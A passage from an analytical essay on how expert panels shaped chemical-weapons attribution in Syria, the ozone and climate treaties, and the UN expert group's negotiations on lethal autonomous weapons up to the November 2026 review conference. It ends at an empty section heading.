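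When a UN investigation does not identify who used chemical weapons, the culprit can accept its report and blame someone else. The Syrian government and the rebels each accused the other of the Ghouta attack, and the UN's findings were compatible with both accounts. Omitting attribution also leaves governments with interests in the war to decide who was responsible. After Halabja, the US State Department suggested that Iran shared the blame. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* traces part of this claim to an American intelligence update. The update's reasoning was that cyanogen chloride had reportedly caused most of the casualties, that Iraq had never used it and that Iran had shown an interest in it. The article suggests that the original allegation may have been conjecture.

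The larger problem in Syria was delay. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW panel to identify perpetrators. Russia vetoed a renewal of its mandate on 24 October 2017, and UN News' *Proof of chemical weapons use in Syria* reports that another attempt was vetoed in November. In 2018 the OPCW's members set up their own investigation team, in a vote that no state could veto. The team takes over once a separate fact-finding mission has established that chemical weapons were used or likely used, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). Syria gave the team none of the information it requested about an attack on Saraqib in February 2018, and the team did not attribute that attack to the Syrian air force until April 2021.

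The investigation of the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, took nearly five years. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports that the investigating team found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian government responsible. By then Syria had been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than nine years.

Naming the culprit sooner might not have stopped these attacks. The UN named Iraq in 1986, and Iraq kept using gas for two more years. Attribution lets other governments know whom to respond to. It may also persuade a sceptical public, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments, but it doesn't make anyone willing to respond.

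Investigators without a mandate to assign blame can still preserve evidence for someone who has one. The 1984 specialists recorded the weight, markings and fuses of the bombs they found, including the Spanish instructions printed on the fuses. Sellström's team measured the angles at which rockets had struck the ground. Such details are much harder to record years later, when the craters have gone and many people have handled the fragments.

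## Scientific panels before the ozone and climate treaties

Unlike the UN's chemical weapons investigators, scientists who study the ozone layer or the climate mostly don't need governments to let them in, because they can sample the air almost anywhere and publish what they find. In the 1980s governments began asking large panels of these scientists to review the published evidence on a hazard, while diplomats negotiated in a separate forum. Later panels on technology, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, draw on this model.

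After the ozone and climate panels, governments made much stronger commitments on ozone than on climate. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The climate convention they signed in 1992 did not require any country to cut emissions.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed ideal when chemists invented them in the 1930s. They don't burn, poison people or corrode metal, and manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foam and the cleaning of circuit boards. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, warned that this stability was a problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in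 two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, after many American companies had already dropped them, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also brought in bans, but the rest of Europe did not.

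In 1984 the US agencies NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) organised an international assessment with several partners, including the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). About 150 scientists worked for more than a year on the report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. It came out in 1986, too late to influence the first treaty, the Vienna Convention, which governments had adopted on 22 March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and share observations, but the convention set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex.

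Two months later, British scientists announced that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole. According to Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), the British team had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe, and American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their software discarded readings so far below the range the models allowed.

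Negotiations on actual limits began in December 1986. Richard Benedick led the American delegation, which wanted strong controls, and the European Community was its main opponent. Benedick recalls coming across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. American industry was more flexible. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs had accepted the idea of international controls. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, suggests that American producers did so because the spray can ban had put them at a disadvantage and they wanted their European competitors to face limits too.

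On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required parties to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80 per cent of those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Parties could produce slightly more than these limits, partly to supply developing countries.

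The negotiators expected the science to change. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made the final reduction to 50 per cent automatic unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise "in the light of the assessments". Governments that wanted to stop at 80 per cent would have needed that majority. The parties also agreed to review all the limits in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter, using reports from expert panels. An earlier draft circulated by UNEP included an option to postpone even the decision on freezing halons until after the 1990 review.

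| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Treaty | Vienna Convention: research and monitoring, no cuts |
| May 1985 | Finding | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1986 | Finding | *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* appears |
| September 1987 | Treaty | Montreal Protocol: CFCs cut by 50 per cent, halons frozen |
| March 1988 | Finding | Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere |
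| March 1988 | Company pledge | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs as substitutes become available |
| May 1989 | Political statement | Governments meeting in Helsinki favour ending CFC use by 2000 |
| July 1989 | Finding | Technology panel judges cuts of 95 to 98 per cent feasible by 2000 |
| June 1990 | Treaty | London amendments: CFCs cut by 100 per cent by 2000 |

### What was still unknown in September 1987

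When diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol, they had a plausible theory and very little direct evidence. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the producing countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The theory implied that more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, but the few measurements taken there showed a decrease.

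The ozone hole was real, but scientists disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine, while others thought unusual air movements or natural chemicals produced at the peak of the solar cycle might explain it. Atmospheric models could not settle the argument because they did not predict a hole. They mostly simulated reactions between gases, but the reactions that matter over Antarctica take place on the surfaces of cloud particles in very cold air.

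An expedition was flying instruments into the ozone hole during the final negotiations of the Montreal Protocol. Its first results came out about two weeks after the signing. David Fahey, one of the scientists involved, told E&E News (*How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*) that the flights produced a "smoking gun plot", a graph that linked high chlorine to low ozone.

Accounts of the ozone hole's influence on the treaty conflict. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, published by the Canadian policy institute IISD, credits the discovery with spurring governments to agree on controls. Benedick says that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks. Both could be right, since a dramatic, unexplained loss of ozone can get politicians' attention even if scientists won't commit to a cause. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) describes the scientific basis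 for the 1987 limits as the theoretical prediction that continued growth in CFCs and halons would eventually cause substantial ozone loss, so the limits did not depend on an explanation of the hole.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

NASA and its partners set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986, with more than 100 scientists, to find out whether ozone was already declining outside Antarctica. The panel reanalysed nearly all of the original measurements, whereas most assessments summarise published papers.

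The reanalysis reduced the most alarming estimate, a loss of about 1 per cent of the world's ozone each year, which earlier reports had based on satellite data. The satellite instruments used a plate that reflected sunlight into them for calibration, and the plate was wearing out at an unknown rate. Scientists had guessed the rate wrongly and mistaken some of the wear for lost ozone. When the panel corrected the satellite readings against simultaneous readings from the ground, the estimated loss fell to 2 to 3 per cent over seven years. Declining solar activity in that period should by itself have reduced ozone by 0.7 to 2 per cent.

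The ground instruments had a longer record. After allowing for the solar cycle and for a regular shift in tropical winds, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had declined by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. In winter the decline was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, while the models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. In some springs, more than half of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared.

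Benedick told the US Senate in 2005 that these findings implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". The panel was more careful, saying that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the loss over Antarctica. It said only that trace gases, mainly CFCs, might explain the northern losses "wholly, or in part". Grundmann understates the agreement when he says that the report contained no consensus on causes, since it did contain one for Antarctica.

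DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed its position soon after the panel announced its results in March 1988. Three American senators had asked the company in February to stop making CFCs, and its chairman had refused in early March. Three weeks after that refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

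This is unusually good evidence that a finding changed a commitment. The Protocol and the senators' request both came before DuPont's refusal, so neither can explain its change of mind on its own. But the finding was not the only influence. DuPont already expected its CFC market to shrink by half, and companies that were ready to sell substitutes might gain from a complete ban. DuPont also had not set a date for meeting its commitment.

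### Why a 50 per cent cut was not enough

CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long that they would keep accumulating even if emissions were halved. If a gas has a lifetime of 100 years, about 1 per cent of it disappears each year. If emissions add 5 per cent a year to the amount already there, halving them to 2.5 per cent still leaves a net increase of 1.5 per cent a year, and keeping the amount steady would take an 80 per cent cut.

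In 1989, UNEP's scientific panel calculated that the Montreal Protocol would not close the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole had begun to form when the atmosphere contained between 1.5 and 2 parts of chlorine per billion, and by 1989 the concentration was about 3. It had to fall by at least a third for the hole to disappear, but the panel expected it to at least double or triple during the next century even if every country obeyed the Protocol. The panel's main option was a complete end to CFCs, halons and two common solvents, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride.

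According to a WMO timeline, the parties agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. They also added the two solvents to the treaty. The adjusted text, reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission, shows that they agreed to meet again in 1992 to try to speed up the cuts. The science had influenced the treaty's scope as well as its timing, because the solvents were among the chemicals that the panel said had to be eliminated. The 2000 deadline is weaker evidence of influence. It matches the technology panel's estimate of what was feasible, but governments had named that date in Helsinki two months before UNEP circulated the estimate.

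González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call the ozone layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore through collective action. Both have long worked for the treaty, González as head of its secretariat, but the decline in chemical use supports their claim. By 2017, countries had stopped using about 99 per cent of the controlled substances.

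### The technology panel

Governments could not decide how fast to give up CFCs without knowing whether substitutes would work, and most of the people who knew worked for companies that used CFCs. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone negotiations, explains how the Protocol's advisers dealt with this. Two American studies had tried to answer the question in 1979. The RAND Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Both had consulted industry and supported its claim that deep cuts would be difficult and dangerous. Advocates of regulation didn't have the technical knowledge to challenge either study.

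In October 1988 a working group of governments set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel divided its 110 experts from 22 countries into teams for refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Each team asked, for each use of the chemicals, what could replace them and how soon.

Electronics companies used one CFC as a solvent to clean circuit boards. The panel found no single replacement for it, but many partial ones, including washing with water, solvents made from plants and manufacturing methods that left nothing to clean off. It concluded that companies could stop using this CFC entirely by 2000. Foam makers could cut their CFC use by 60 to 70 per cent by 1993. Cars were harder, because many vehicles with CFC air conditioning would still be on the road after 2000. Overall, the panel judged that countries could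 reduce their use of the five CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000.

This estimate depended on new chemicals that had not finished safety testing. The panel expected two families, HCFCs and HFCs, to replace up to 40 per cent of the CFC market, and changes to products and processes to cover the rest. The chemicals worked, and the panel had answered the question about feasibility well. But governments later had to phase out HCFCs because they also damage ozone, and in 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs because they warm the climate.

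Companies do not usually help officials write rules against them, and Parson thinks they did so here mainly because the Protocol had already threatened their supply of CFCs. A company that depended on CFCs had to replace at least half of them, and the panel's teams had more expertise than even the largest firm. Members were protected from antitrust law, so competitors could work together. They also learned which substitutes were likely to sell and gained standing among their peers. Parson says that when companies believed they could still block further controls, they sent weaker people, and the resulting reports were poor. When a judgment could determine whether a particular company's product succeeded or failed, its experts withheld information.

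The panel handled conflicts of interest partly by excluding the CFC producers, whom governments distrusted after their long resistance to regulation. The producers had no part in the first assessment and were not admitted until 1990. They still contributed indirectly, because fifteen of them sponsored a 1989 study of the safety of substitutes, which the WMO published as an appendix to the scientific panel's report.

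The panel also relied on rivalry among the members it admitted. A team might include an engineer whose company sold one substitute, another whose company sold a competing one, and a third from a manufacturer that would have to pay for either. If the first exaggerated, the other two had the knowledge and the motive to object. The panel had ground rules too, but Parson considers the balance of interests the stronger protection.

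It protected against some biases better than others. Andersen and colleagues say that the panel favoured experts from organisations that had already pledged to stop using CFCs, who might be too optimistic about how easily others could follow. Stephen Andersen co-chaired the panel, so he is well placed to know how it chose its members. However, according to Parson, the panel's estimates usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious, and critics called it too timid about as often as too bold.

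### Benedick and Parson on the role of science

Benedick calls science and scientists "unquestionably the indispensable element" in the Protocol's success. He reasons that nobody would have suspected CFCs without a few curious researchers, and that governments with opposing interests needed a shared body of data before they could agree on anything. He does not mean that scientists had proved their case by 1987. American law also made it easier to act without proof, because since 1977 regulators had needed only a reasonable expectation of harm to the ozone layer.

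Parson considers the organised assessments more important than the discoveries. The theory dates from 1974, and ten years of argument followed without a treaty, so the theory alone can't explain why governments acted when they did. In his view, authoritative assessments limited what opponents of controls could plausibly claim. He attributes little of the eventual fall in CFC use to the original treaty, and most of it to the later tightening of the limits and a large amount of new technology, much of which the technology panel's members had identified or spread.

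Benedick and Parson are partly answering different questions, since Benedick mainly explains why there was a treaty and Parson why it worked so well. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he also has some interest in a story in which far-sighted people took a risk and were proved right. Grundmann doubts that science drove events in either stage, and points to the spray can ban and the commercial interests that followed from it. Public pressure doesn't seem to have forced governments to act. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites a poll taken a few months after the signing in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems.

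The dates suggest that scientific findings influenced the second commitment more than the first. In 1987 the American companies' change of position was probably as important as anything in the assessments, and it came before the evidence on the ozone hole. Between 1987 and 1990 the main new facts were scientific and technical. Scientists established what had caused the hole and showed that a 50 per cent cut could not repair it, and engineers found that much deeper cuts were possible.

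### The climate panel and the 1992 convention

In the 1980s a small group of largely self-selected scientists advised UNEP and the WMO on climate change. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for the last round of talks at Montreal, Benedick proposed that the United States push for a larger, more varied group backed by governments. Officials in the Reagan administration who had opposed him on ozone liked the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups disliked it for the same reason. In a 2001 address to American physicists, Benedick said he had expected that "governments would sooner be co-opted by the science than vice versa".

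UNEP and the WMO founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists would review published research and do no new research of their own. In their first report, in 1990, they said they were certain that human activities were increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the earth. They predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions were not controlled. The warming of 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century was small enough that it could have been natural, and they did not expect to detect the human contribution unequivocally for at least another ten years. They also calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 per cent.

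In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to write a climate treaty. The committee was separate from the IPCC. Many developing countries preferred this because scientists from rich countries dominated the panel. The committee first met in February 1991 and finished the convention in May 1992, in time for governments to sign it at the Rio summit in June.

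The parties accepted the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not specify the level. They took on binding duties to report their emissions and adopt policies on climate change. Industrialised countries also agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but this aim was not binding, mainly because the United States refused to accept targets and deadlines.

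The IPCC's report had some influence on the start of the climate treaty talks, which began within months. Few people outside the field could have described the problem on their own. *From Science to Policy*, an analysis by a political scientist at MIT, adds that the weather helped because it seemed to confirm the forecasts. A well-known example was the hot American summer of 1988.

### Approving a summary line by line

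Each IPCC report has long chapters, which scientists write and control, and a short summary for policymakers, which most officials and journalists read. The scientists also draft the summary, but government delegates then meet to review it line by line and must approve each sentence by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that would contradict the chapters.

The main benefit, as with other reports adopted by consensus, is that governments find it hard to disown what their own delegates have approved. The process also makes delegates read the evidence closely. Parson considers its aims of careful review, openness and democratic accountability legitimate.

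The approval process is also slow, and it gives governments control over the summary, the part of the report that matters most politically. A country that depends on oil exports can hold out for vaguer wording or the removal of a sentence. Readers can check for this by comparing the summary with the chapters, but few do. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The first ozone panels produced their findings in about nine months.

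Governments never approved the ozone panels' conclusions in this way. *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* describes how the scientific panel sends its chapters to outside reviewers and then holds a week-long meeting, where the scientists themselves settle the summary. In 1998, according to NOAA, 124 scientists reviewed the chapters by mail and 73 people attended the meeting. Governments rarely challenged the technology panel's conclusions, even though they had not approved them.

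A panel can be influential without governments approving its summary line by line, at least where they have already agreed to act on a problem and mainly want to know how. Governments had no such agreement when the IPCC was founded, and several important ones might have ignored the panel or refused to join it without some control over the summary.

Parson more specifically criticizes the IPCC for using the same procedure for technology as for atmospheric science. Its assessments of how to cut emissions came mostly from academics working on broad themes, with very few people from industry, and he found them too vague to help anyone. He suggested copying the ozone teams in narrow areas where companies would benefit from taking part. The suggestion was sensible, but the ozone teams had worked because companies already faced a binding cut, which most companies did not face in climate policy.

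### Why similar panels were followed by different commitments

The strength of the evidence does not explain the difference. Governments promised to halve CFC use before anyone had detected a global loss of ozone, but they declined to promise any cut in greenhouse gases even though scientists had already measured some warming and were certain of more. Benedick argues that the consequences of ozone loss were clearer, whereas nobody could say when or where serious climate damage would occur. This is fair, but the size of the future ozone loss was also very uncertain in 1987.

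The number of producers explains more of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. Grundmann cites a finding that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. North America, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80 per cent of consumption. A handful of governments could therefore solve most of the problem among themselves, and they put trade restrictions in the treaty to discourage others from staying out. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, farms, vehicles and buildings in every country. Grundmann goes too far in saying that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty. In 1990 they obtained a fund to cover their extra costs, because rising demand in countries like China and India could have undone the cuts elsewhere.

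Replacing CFCs was also cheap. In 1987 an international team working for the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that substitutes would cost 3 to 5 times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so the extra cost was between $2.60 and $7 a kilogram. DuPont had estimated in 1972 that the world emitted nearly a billion pounds of CFCs a year, or about 450 million kilograms. Replacing that amount one for one would have cost roughly $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year, and the technology panel estimated that only about 40 per cent of demand would need a substitute chemical. CFC use had grown since 1972, and these figures leave out the cost of new equipment, but the total was still far less than the cost of replacing coal, oil and gas.

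The countries that had to pay to protect the ozone layer would also have suffered much of the harm from its loss. UNEP's report estimated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would raise the number of non-melanoma skin cancers by 3 per cent. The losses that the Ozone Trends Panel had measured over North America and Europe would therefore, if they lasted, mean 5 to 9 per cent more cases, mainly among light-skinned people. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". With climate change, by contrast, many of the countries most at risk have contributed little to the problem, and the largest emitters could expect much of the damage to fall on other people or later generations.

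Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, objects to critics who call the ozone treaty an easy victory with nothing to teach climate negotiators. On the other side, *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the Montreal Protocol can be a model only for problems that share its important features, and that climate change does not share them. Benedick has a point about hindsight. In 1979 respected experts thought that cutting American CFC use by more than half was impossible at any price. People discovered how cheap substitutes could be, largely because a treaty and a panel had given them reasons to look, so the low cost was partly a result of the commitment.

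The later treatment of HFCs helps separate these explanations. HFCs barely affect ozone, so the only reason to limit them is that they warm the climate. In 2016, after a team of scientists had published estimates of how much warming HFCs would cause, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to binding reductions. Governments had refused that kind of obligation for greenhouse gases in general in 1992. But HFCs came from a small industry that was already developing replacements, and their producers and users belonged to a treaty system that had been giving them technical advice, and paying poorer countries' costs, for more than 25 years.

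## The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons

In the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, government delegates wrote the whole report themselves, and any one of them could block it. On the climate panel, by contrast, scientists draft the summaries and government delegates approve them. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. The delegates had no authority to negotiate a treaty, yet by 2026 they were arguing late into the night over words that might end up in one.

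### The weapons and the forum

A lethal autonomous weapon system can select a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. After a person activates it, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of the target. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely flown drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a person decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

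The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Many of its 128 parties want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia and the United States say this law is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new treaty because it thinks the weapons' effects are too hard to predict and limit.

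### From exchanging views to drafting

The first meetings, in 2014, were informal. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties created a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. It began work in 2017. A formal group has to adopt reports, so delegates now had to agree on wording as well as hear one another's views.

In 2019 the governments in the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which they could accept without giving up any weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) quotes the principle that humans must retain responsibility "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another principle confirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

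Dozens of countries wanted the CCW's December 2021 review conference to authorise treaty negotiations, but Russia, the United States and others refused. The parties let the group continue without a concrete goal, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

The parties reconvened the group each year, and the mandate they agreed in November 2023 came much closer to negotiating. For 2024 to 2026, the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and the elements were parts that could later be used to draft it. Supporters of a treaty got a task that would produce something like a draft, while opponents could still say that the work need not lead to a treaty.

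The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" and revised it as delegates discussed it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. Like the scientists of 1958, the delegates bargained without a mandate to do so. When he opened the last session, in den Bosch said of the mandate, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the UN (2026). But when he presented the finished report to a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, he called its contents the product of "sustained negotiation and compromise", according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

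### What the group could find out

The group had no inspectors, ran no tests and had no right to examine anyone's weapons. Delegates relied on their governments' positions, expert briefings and working papers. UNODA (2026) lists five working papers for the final year, only two of them from governments (Egypt and Türkiye). During the last session, the UN's disarmament research institute also ran four workshops in which delegates applied the law to imagined battles.

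None of this could show how often an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The group also couldn't establish which attacks had been autonomous, since public information often doesn't reveal how much a person was involved. Both sides in the legal argument depend on such facts. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm done in war, and the ICRC argues that their users can't reliably predict what they will do. Armies could partly test both claims on a firing range, but they would have to share the results.

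Governments seem unlikely to share much. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require governments to hand over source code, training data or proprietary technology. The United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. The group's main findings were therefore which wording all governments would accept and where they disagreed.

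### Describing an autonomous weapon

Describing the weapons took more than a decade. Most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", because an autonomous weapon might only injure people or wreck buildings. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while most others thought that "select" already included "identify". According to Bruun and colleagues, these arguments were really about how many existing weapons a future agreement would affect. A description that was too broad, for example, might include ordinary guided missiles.

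The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) kept "lethal" and listed all three functions. According to a UN transcript, on the last day of the talks In den Bosch read out the group's understanding that a weapon counts under the final version if it can perform these functions, whatever its makers designed it for. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if it was built mainly for remote control.

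He also distinguished targets that people select from targets that the weapon selects. The description covers a weapon sent to attack any armoured vehicle it finds, but apparently not a missile that officers fire at a particular enemy formation they have picked out.

Lawyers can work with this distinction, but it would be hard to check. Two drones can look identical from outside even if only one has software that lets it fire without approval. The governments that accepted the description have not offered to let anyone inspect the software.

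### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Many states favour a two-tier agreement. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and set limits and requirements for all the others. Stated so generally, the ban adds little, since using such weapons is already illegal. Governments disagree about which weapons the ban should cover, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes how they divided over this in 2024.

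| Proposed limit | Supporters included | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot reasonably anticipate or control | Most states | Russia |
| Ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace back to a responsible person | Austria, Mexico, Pakistan, Palestine, ICRC | United States |
| Allow attacks only on objects, and only where there are no civilians | New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine, ICRC | Germany, Israel, United Kingdom |

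Some states that opposed the last proposal did not oppose a treaty. Germany joined a 2025 statement calling for negotiations but, like Israel and Britain, argued that whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances. An autonomous weapon that shoots at ships in the open sea poses different risks from one that targets people in a town. The ICRC responds that some uses, above all targeting people directly, are unacceptable anywhere.

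Governments also disagreed about how much control a person must have. Some wanted "meaningful human control", while others said that the need for human involvement varies with the situation. The chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states liked it. The United States objected that the term was new and not a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

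### The last night

The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, although the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, after In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock. The report describes the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law needs human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. It also covers ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

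Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the text during the talks. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Some of the substance may remain in different wording. In den Bosch said that the measures on risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

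The late changes are unsurprising under the consensus rule. Delegates had worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so three years of provisional agreement could still collapse on the final evening. A government that would be happy with no report could ask for more changes than a government that badly wanted one.

The number of parties makes this worse. If each of the 128 had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 per cent. In reality governments influence one another, and few want to block a text alone. But a sentence that nearly all of them support may still be blocked.

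The leading military powers accepted what was left. At the preparatory meeting, the United States moved away from its earlier objections and praised the group for explaining why control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law.

Governments accepted the report by consensus but disagreed about whether it should lead to a binding agreement. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated that the passages on control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement. Austria called the report the basis for negotiating one.

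### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations wanted the review conference to allow one year for negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations. Russia wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. The United States asked for several more years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions.

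The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but they did not decide whether it would be binding. The expert group will write the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

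The new mandate has the group work on the instrument itself rather than its elements, so in practice delegates will be negotiating its text. The question they have avoided since 2014 remains open, and if the group decides its recommendation by consensus, any government that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation for one. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result "disappointing, but it could have been much worse", as quoted in Greek in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

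### The General Assembly

Countries that want a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Austria sponsored resolutions there in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first led to a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, who called in July 2024 for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The second led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where the 96 states attending could discuss matters that get little time under the CCW, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups.

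In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia and Israel. China abstained. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument.

That is more than twice as many as had said they were ready to negotiate in Geneva. Some of the difference comes from states outside the CCW, but voting for a resolution also commits a government to very little. The Assembly can adopt a text that one country has blocked elsewhere, as it did with the test ban in 1996, but it cannot make any state sign a treaty.

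States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners credit those treaties with making the weapons unacceptable almost everywhere. Diplomats replied in 2021 that a ban would achieve little if the countries developing autonomous weapons did not join.

### A shared vocabulary or a way to delay

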